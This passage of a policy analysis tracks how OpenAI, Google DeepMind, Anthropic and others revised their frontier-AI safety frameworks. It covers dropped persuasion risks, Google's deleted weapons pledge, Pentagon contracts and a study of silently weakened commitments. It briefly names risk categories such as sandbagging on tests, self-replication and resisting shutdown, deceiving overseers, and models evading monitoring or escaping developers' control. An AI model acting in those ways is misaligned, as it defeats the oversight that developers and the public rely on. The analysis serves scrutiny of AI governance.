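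Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be something people cannot already cause with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions, but it did not specify which criteria persuasion failed.

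The last criterion is a more likely reason for the change than severity alone, because OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk set nearly the same threshold for severity. Propaganda usually works slowly enough for journalists, political opponents and courts to respond, whereas a pandemic may be beyond control before anyone identifies it. But this argument doesn't cover everything in the old category, since a phishing message can give a spy access to a network within minutes.

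Experts disagreed about the decision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, who called it a mistake given that language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it.

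An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service. The researcher considered persuasion hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. There is some support for calling it ambiguous, since a persuasive model can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

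OpenAI's new framework no longer required any persuasion tests before release, even though the company had just concluded that its tests missed important dangers. The best argument for the change is that persuasion is hard to test, but that only justifies replacing weak tests with better ones or adding checks after release.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the persuasion category, though no public evidence shows that it influenced the decision. A company can block questions about pathogens without affecting most customers, but persuasive writing is part of what customers pay for. In a sample scorecard from 2023, OpenAI imagined safeguards that made a model no more convincing than a low-quality article. Few people would want to buy that model, and the safeguards would have weakened it for harmless uses as well as harmful ones. The category may therefore have been badly designed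 as well as commercially inconvenient.

### Tracked and research categories

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that do not yet meet its five criteria. For these it promises to study how harm might occur, develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. The list covers:

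- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Part of the old persuasion category remains on OpenAI's list, since long-range autonomy includes social engineering and undermining safeguards includes deception. But OpenAI did not list persuasion itself, even though the list is partly for abilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. If the problem with persuasion was that it is hard to measure, this list would have been the obvious place for it.

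The new list added sandbagging as a separate concern, and some experts praised the revision for its attention to replication and evading safeguards. However, OpenAI had made a stronger promise about replication in 2023. It classed a model that could profitably survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instruction as critical for autonomy, and promised not to develop such a model further until safeguards had reduced the risk. Under the revision, the "potential response" is to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then have to write the threshold and its consequences after discovering the danger, when a delay would be most expensive.

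OpenAI gave fuller reasons for moving its nuclear weapons category. It said that it cannot study these weapons properly without classified information, and that anyone who wanted to build one would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. The lack of classified information had already limited its tests of GPT-4.5. It gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required expert knowledge. It concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that this judgement was limited by what it could test.

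### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially, but the level still falls under Google's general rules on misuse. Under those rules, before Google releases a model that has reached the level, an internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level). Google's misalignment levels had no such requirement at the time.

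Google included manipulation as a risk but recommended less costly security for the model's weights, because it recognised that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

A spokesperson told Axios that the company had also developed new evaluations to measure the risk in human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them either to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI model tried to steer them, explicitly or not. The researchers then measured attitudes again, as well as behaviour, and explained the experiment to the participants. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. Such an experiment can't reproduce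 a campaign that reaches a whole country, but it measures persuasion much more directly than a game against GPT-4o.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the manipulation level and recommended stronger security for it. It added lower Tracked Capability Levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. It also removed the second of its two illustrative misalignment levels, which covered models that might undermine human control even when someone was monitoring their reasoning. It now relies on its thresholds for automated research to cover these more dangerous models.

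### OpenAI's text for regulators

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published policies in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document for regulators. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it overlaps heavily with the old persuasion category.

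The new text also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so it could cover a manipulation campaign too small to count under the Framework.

OpenAI's commitments on manipulation are much less definite than they were in 2023. For the other three risks, OpenAI defines tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can reveal real manipulation campaigns that no laboratory test would capture, but only after the model is in use.

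One general rule could still stop a release. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, and it must document why it considers the risk acceptable. But for manipulation, the framework doesn't define an acceptable level or require a test that could show a model had exceeded it.

OpenAI's new text gives more attention to loss of control, which it divides into three tiers. At the second, a model is broadly equivalent to a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many forms of monitoring. At the third, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and its developers can no longer reliably detect whether it is escaping their control. These tiers restore some of the coverage lost when OpenAI broke up the autonomy category. But most of them are exploratory too, and OpenAI does not assign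 a particular safeguard to each one. In 2023, a critical autonomy score would have stopped further development, whereas the only explicit ban in the new text is on deployment.

### Where the categories are now

It is less clear whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI added or dropped risk categories in 2026. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in Meta's framework, eight in Microsoft's and ten in xAI's June revision, but sorts commitments by function, such as testing or disclosure, not by hazard. A new commitment might add a risk category or just require another report on an existing one.

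The table covers the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from the abilities it had promised to watch.

| Category | Company | Change | Date | Present home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | OpenAI | Dropped | April 2025 | Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI | Tracked to research | April 2025 | Research Categories; weapons section of the Frontier Governance Framework |
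| Long-range autonomy and replication | OpenAI | Tracked to research | April 2025 | Research Categories; partly covered by loss-of-control tiers |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Split from autonomy, still tracked | April 2025 | Preparedness Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind | Added, exploratory | September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | Removed from watch list | February 2026 | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
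| Misalignment | Google DeepMind | Illustrative to tracked | April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI | Added without tiers | May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Loss of control | OpenAI | Added with three tiers | May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework |

### How to judge a dropped category

The best reason for a company to drop a risk category is evidence that the hazard is small. OpenAI came closer to providing such evidence for nuclear weapons than for persuasion. Someone who gets advice on nuclear weapons from a model still needs fissile material, so physical barriers remain even if the tests miss something. Persuasion has no such barrier, because a propagandist can use a message as soon as the model has written it. OpenAI's medium scores for persuasion showed that its models had not reached the high level on the available tests, but the company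 itself had said that those tests missed much of the danger.

Dropping a category also matters less if another document contains an equivalent duty. That document should require someone to test for the risk before release and specify what happens if the result is bad, not just mention the risk. The Model Spec guides the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and the usage rules restrict its customers, but neither requires OpenAI to withhold a model that turns out to be dangerously persuasive.

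Suppose an experiment found that a new model could sway voters as effectively as a gifted national campaigner. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until safeguards reduced its score to medium. The current Preparedness Framework requires nothing in response. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, without a threshold to guide it.

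If Google judged that a model had reached its threshold for manipulation, the company would need an approved safety case before releasing it. But if a rival's public model was just as manipulative and less well protected, Google could take that into account, so reaching the threshold might not delay the release for long.

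## Google's removal of its weapons and surveillance pledge

Google's 2018 AI Principles named kinds of work the company would refuse, however capable or well protected its models were. A safety framework, by contrast, usually lets a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold go ahead once its safeguards are good enough. Google's ban on weapons had no threshold to raise and no required safeguards to relax, so the company could weaken it only by interpreting it more generously or deleting it, and on 4 February 2025 it deleted the ban.

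### The Project Maven protests

Google made the pledge in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes their demand for a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published its principles days later, on 7 June 2018.

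Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
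- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the first item let Google weigh benefits against risks. The other three ruled out any project that Google judged to fit their descriptions.

The pledge was less than the staff had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It was unclear whether the pledge covered Maven. In an article carried by TechYes, Google said that the new rules arguably permitted the project but that it was uncomfortably close to what they prohibited. How much the pledge restricted Google therefore depended partly on how cautiously the company interpreted it.

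At first Google interpreted the pledge cautiously. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been the only reason. In 2021, with the pledge still in force, Google signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

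### What replaced the list

Google warned in its *AI Principles* that the list containing its weapons and surveillance pledge "may evolve", and in 2025 it removed the list. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, replaced it with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" of specific work.

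Google had already applied nearly the same test in 2018 to the first item on the list and to any work not on it. It has now extended the test to weapons and surveillance, which it used to refuse outright.

Suppose an allied government offered Google $500 million to build software that finds enemy fighters in drone video and sends their positions to an armed drone. Under the 2018 text, Google would have had to refuse, because the software's principal purpose is to help injure people. This would have been true even if an officer had to approve each strike and Google believed that more accurate targeting would spare civilians.

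Under the 2025 text, Google could count the civilians spared and the ally's defence as benefits and weigh them against the risks of mistaken identity and later misuse. Two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider could not show that either had broken the policy. Google also considers whether a project needs custom work or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". This resembles the marginal-risk argument in the safety frameworks, since a customer that can buy the same technology elsewhere gains less from Google. Google considered similar factors in 2018, but could not use them to justify a project on its list of prohibited applications.

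The post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to see what Google had removed. A year later, Google (2026) said the revision reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

In the same post, Google also announced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first version with a competitor clause. The framework does not replace the pledge, because it has no rule against selling a model for use in weapons.

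### Two kinds of rivalry

Google gave several reasons for the revision. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common standards. It also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". It wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

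The first two reasons explain why a company might update its principles, but not why it should drop a ban on weapons. The argument for dropping the ban rests on rivalry between states. If authoritarian governments equip their forces with AI and democracies do not, the democracies may be unable to defend themselves. This is a serious argument for some military work. Google's old ban would have prevented it from building, for example, a targeting system for a democracy under invasion.

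It is a poor argument for the rest of the change. The surveillance clause covered only practices that violated international norms, so it did not restrict surveillance work for democracies that respected those norms. Google could also have made an exception for democratic customers and kept the ban for everyone else, but it lifted the ban for all customers.

Google did not cite commercial rivalry as a reason for dropping the ban. By February 2025, other American developers were already selling AI for defence work or letting defence contractors use their models. This made Google's pledge more costly, because contracts it refused would go to competitors. But it also weakened the national security argument, since the US military would still have had AI without Google. Google's participation would matter to national defence mainly if its models were better than the alternatives, or if the military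 was safer with several suppliers. Both are plausible, but Google did not make either argument in its post.

*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) objected two days later that Google had replaced a clear commitment with "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". The new principles call for human oversight and due diligence to align with "user goals, social responsibility" and principles of human rights. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives company policies, found this wording still in place in September 2026. The criticism seems fair, because a military customer's goals may conflict with other people's rights.

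The most detailed criticism from Google's own staff came from Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the company's later deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, then the unit's chief executive and a co-author of the 2025 announcement, told staff that the principles had not changed. Hassabis was right that Google still weighed benefits against risks, but Turner objects that a principle has to bind a company before a deal is offered, and that people decide case by case when they have no principle. Turner adds that even if democracies must compete with China, Google could supply them and still refuse particular uses.

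### Google's military work since 2025

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform that runs on Google's Gemini models. Its daily users grew from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Google's 2018 pledge would probably not have barred the company from providing a general assistant for military staff, since it allowed work such as training and recruitment.

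The agreement that Google signed on 27 April 2026 is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Google and a Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Google's models for classified work, reportedly for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) says that the military uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things.

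The contract reportedly says that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons without adequate human control. The phrase "should not" appears to create no enforceable duty. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that Google cannot veto lawful uses.

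The old pledge covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its principal purpose, so it would have applied to a version of Gemini that the military set up to choose targets, even if a human approved each strike. A lawyer could argue that the pledge would have allowed the 2026 agreement because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model such as Gemini is not to injure anyone, but that argument addresses only purpose. In 2018 Google considered analysing drone footage too close to what the pledge prohibited. If it had read the pledge as cautiously in 2026, it could not have signed without a binding limit on targeting.

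The surveillance clause would have caused a similar problem. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that US agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Such a programme could be lawful in the United States and still violate internationally accepted norms. The old pledge would have required Google to refuse it, whereas the contract requires only that the government act lawfully.

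The deal is hard to reconcile even with Google's current test. According to Claw Times, Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice-president, told employees in January 2026 that the company's guide was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Turner points out that Google cannot make that comparison if it doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the models. Google could weigh the agreement as a whole, but it has left the Pentagon to judge each use.

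The test can still lead Google to refuse work. Turner, who accepts that the review process sometimes has "teeth", reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. A project openly described as a drone weapon would give reviewers a specific use to assess, unlike an agreement covering every lawful purpose.

Google's employees had less influence than in 2018. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 of them published a letter to Pichai hours before news of the agreement broke, and the number later rose to around a thousand. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists. The company could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google told the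 Washington Examiner that it was "proud" to belong to a broad group of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, Biddle reports. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left in August. Turner welcomed Dean's departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.

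In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Deleting the pledge had not convinced them that Google would never act on it again.

### Looser rules at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their military-use rules before Google did. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies, but still forbade customers to use its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said that some national security work, such as tools to protect critical software, fitted its mission. Under this narrower rule, it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril in December 2024 to work on systems to counter drones.

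Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use. The company made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted an older Llama model. Meta could do little to enforce the ban against people who had already downloaded the model, so it had mainly restrained users who were willing to comply.

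Both changes were narrower than Google's. OpenAI kept a rule against weapons and Meta named the customers it would exempt, while Google kept no specific ban on weapons or surveillance. In February 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes in classified systems. It said the agreement protected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After staff and customers protested, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Lawyers who spoke to Nolan thought OpenAI's terms were stronger than Google's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

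### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic kept its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon wanted it to drop. The company had already loosened its terms for national security customers, and the military had used Claude since 2024. The two bans are much narrower than Google's 2018 pledge, since they would allow Claude to help with targeting under human control and don't protect foreigners from surveillance.

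The dispute began in autumn 2025 over terms for GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the events that followed from the appeal court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic published the version of its safety framework that dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Two days later it refused Hegseth's demand.

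Between 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This ban threatened Anthropic's income from large corporate customers as well as its government sales.

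Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to Huamani (2026), she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement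 of restrictions" as such a risk. The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems, while Lin's ruling against the government's wider measures remains in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) reports that the court had not decided by 20 November.

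If the Washington ruling stands, promises of this kind will be riskier to make, because the government could treat a developer's public limits on military use of its models as a security risk. Google signed its agreement two months after Anthropic's designation, and Turner had warned Google's lawyers that the government could use the same threat against the company.

Anthropic also responded to competitive pressure differently on different commitments. It gave up its promise to pause because it feared losing ground to less careful rivals, yet it kept its military limits when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. One likely reason is that a long pause could make Anthropic fall behind the frontier, while refusing two military uses left it free to keep training and selling its models. The government's retaliation, however, made the refusal far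 more expensive than the loss of one customer.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. On 1 May, the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, in agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner had hoped that Google would also refuse and so strengthen Anthropic's position. The Pentagon would have had more reason to negotiate over the limits if two of the leading developers had refused.

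## How often revisions weaken commitments, and how often companies say so

Readers had to compare Google's old and new principles to see that it had dropped its weapons ban. Zhu compared safety frameworks in the same way, recording whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker and whether the company had disclosed the change.

### How the comparison works

Zhu collected 43 files: 31 labelled versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, nine files that a company had replaced without changing the version name, and three Korean texts from the internet company Naver. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full. Of the seven omitted pairs, one is Google DeepMind's first revision and six are Anthropic's. For five of those six, Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every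 textual difference between two versions.

For each pair of versions, Zhu listed every commitment in the earlier one and looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one. Zhu then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and searched the later version for new commitments. This produced 710 rows. Anthropic's language model Claude made the first pass, following a written codebook, and Zhu reviewed its work.

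Zhu counted only material changes, those affecting at least one of six features of a commitment, such as its scope or its place on the scale from "must" to "recommend". This excluded edits that only reworded a commitment. Most of the material changes affected scope, responsibility or consequences, so tracking only the verbs would have missed them.

Finally, Zhu read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change counted as "announced." If the company named the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change, it counted as "partly announced." All other changes counted as "silent," regardless of the company's motive.

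One row shows how the coding worked. In its 2023 framework OpenAI wrote, "We will also continue to enable external research and government access", so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. The word "will" puts this commitment at the top of the scale, and Zhu categorized it as third-party involvement. The 2025 framework has no such sentence, so the first pass recorded the commitment as removed. When Zhu had the model repeat the coding three times, each run matched the commitment to a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Zhu agreed and changed "removed" to "weakened". The change is material because it made the commitment optional.

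OpenAI published an announcement and a twelve-item changelog with the revision, but did not mention external or government access in either. This row therefore counts as both a weakened commitment and a silent change.

### Which way commitments moved

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments in the twelve pairs, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table groups the results by company and shows how many commitments each one added. The last column gives weakenings as a share of all material changes, including additions.

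| Company | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share | Commitments added | Share with additions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 | 88% | 48 | 62% |
| Naver | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 | 46% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 | 43% |
| xAI | 66 | 43 | 65% | 22 | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 23 | 59% | 19 | 40% |
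| Meta | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 | 14% |
| All | 306 | 230 | 75% | 173 | 48% |

In nine of the twelve pairs, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The exceptions were Meta's 2026 revision, Google DeepMind's version 3.1, and a late 2025 xAI revision that changed only four existing commitments and weakened one. Google DeepMind's average combines two very different revisions. Weakenings made up 74% of its changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 but only 38% in version 3.1. The overall result doesn't depend on any single company. Excluding Anthropic lowers the overall share of weakenings to 67%, and excluding any other company makes less difference.

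Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings and flagged 54 of them. If all 54 counted as strengthenings instead, weakenings would still be the majority, at about 58% of the total.

Part of the imbalance may come from how strong the commitments were to begin with. A promise that already says "will" cannot rise further on the scale of strength, though a company can still widen its scope or lower its threshold. Companies may also tend to strengthen a framework by writing new commitments, as Google DeepMind did with its lower Tracked Capability Levels, and to weaken it by editing old ones.

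Including the 173 additions in the denominator lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to about 48% of all material changes. Meta accounts for a third of the additions, and its own share drops from 46% to 14%. Zhu's figures also imply that about 43% of the commitments in the earlier versions came out of a revision weaker, removed or relocated. Across the twelve pairs, those versions contained about 536 commitments, of which companies left roughly 230 materially unchanged.

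The 43% is the most relevant figure for someone who relies on a particular promise, because it is the average risk that the promise will not survive the next revision intact. The 75% applies once a company has decided to alter an existing promise. The 48% describes the mix of edits in a typical revision. Companies can improve it most easily, because each minor duty they add lowers it.

These percentages don't measure whether a framework became safer overall, because they count every change equally. Microsoft's switch to less frequent reviews of its framework and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause scaling each count as one weakening. Additions vary just as much in importance. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence saying that a company "may" consult outside experts is a new commitment, although it hardly binds the company.

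Zhu found that 56 of the 60 changes Anthropic's version 3.0 made to existing commitments weakened them, while GovAI pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any of the protections it already had in place. Both findings can be right, because the most important promises Anthropic withdrew concerned models more powerful than those it had at the time. A reader could therefore reasonably find the revision less alarming for the models of February 2026 than for their successors.

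### How much companies disclosed

Companies gave some account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contain 392 material changes, including additions. Companies announced 140 of them, partly announced 134, and did not announce the other 118.

Zhu calculates the share that the accounts fail to identify, called the silent revision rate, in two ways. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

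- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392, or about 64%
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392, or about 30%

Companies mentioned a third of all changes only vaguely. Microsoft, for example, doubled the interval between its reviews, but its changelog describes this only as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Meta, by contrast, fully announced one of its most important weakenings, giving both the old and the new rule for high-risk models in its changelog.

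OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, weakened a commitment in a footnote that the changelog did not mention. Under the footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, versions made by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This may be sensible for most such versions, since they are usually no more capable than the original, but fine-tuning can add a skill.

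The strict rate is more useful to someone who wants to know exactly what a company now promises, while the lenient rate is fairer to a company that points readers to the right part of the document. Both rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text, because a company that announces a change to a whole section may leave ten commitments unidentified. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

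Both rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any revision to compare with the text. Excluding it makes the industry look slightly better. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

Companies were also less open about some kinds of change than others. They failed to identify 78% of changes to governance on the strict measure, compared with 46% of changes to which dangers they would test for. The direction of the change mattered as well:

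| Direction | Changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 57 | 69 | 61 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 26 | 12 | 16 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 57 | 53 | 41 | 62% | 27% |

On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that Zhu found could easily be due to chance. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to identify it clearly if it was a strengthening.

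This finding is narrower than "companies hide the bad news" and less certain than Zhu's statistical test suggests. The test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 2%, but it treats all 241 changes as independent. A company usually writes one account for a whole revision, so the descriptions of its changes share an author and a level of detail. Looking at each revision separately is safer. Weakenings had the higher strict rate in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, at least seven would come out that way about 3.5% of the time. But some of these comparisons rest on very few strengthenings, such as the two in OpenAI's revision.

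### Redlines, lists and narrative posts

Anthropic published a redline for five of the 19 pairs. Another six came with an itemised list of changes, and four with a narrative explanation, usually a blog post. The remaining four, all xAI's, came with none of these.

The strict rate was 61% for the five revisions with lists and 70% for the three with narratives, but with so few revisions, Zhu could not rule out chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions "narrative", 13% would produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

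Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but contained three distinct items, and it left 58 of 86 material changes (67%) unidentified on the strict measure. In it, Anthropic explained at length why it could no longer make certain promises alone, but did not mention that it had dropped its list of capabilities needing further investigation or moved its plans for security audits to another document. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long but contained six items, and it left 48% of material changes unidentified on the same measure, the lowest share of the eight.

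Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, although Microsoft's account had six brief items and left 18 of its 21 changes unidentified. The tendency nearly disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to explain, so it is weak evidence that lists work better.

A redline shows every change, so it automatically scores zero for unidentified changes. To see how much this helped, Zhu separately traced Anthropic's redlined revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision made five material changes, four of which weakened commitments, and the redline marked all five. Anthropic's written summaries left two of the five unidentified on the strict measure.

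But the redline did not distinguish those five changes from corrected dates and single-word edits, and Anthropic published nothing saying whether the two changes left out of its summaries strengthened or weakened its commitments. Redlines also work best for light revisions. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It would have been largely crossed-out text followed by new text, and readers would still have needed a list matching each old promise to whatever replaced it.

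Readers also need the earlier version to check a company's description of what changed. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them.

### Edits without a new version number

A changelog does not help readers who do not know that the document was revised. Meta had edited version 1.1 of its framework by late March 2025, and Zhu judged two of the edits to be material. One narrowed the framework's scope to models that exceed the existing frontier.

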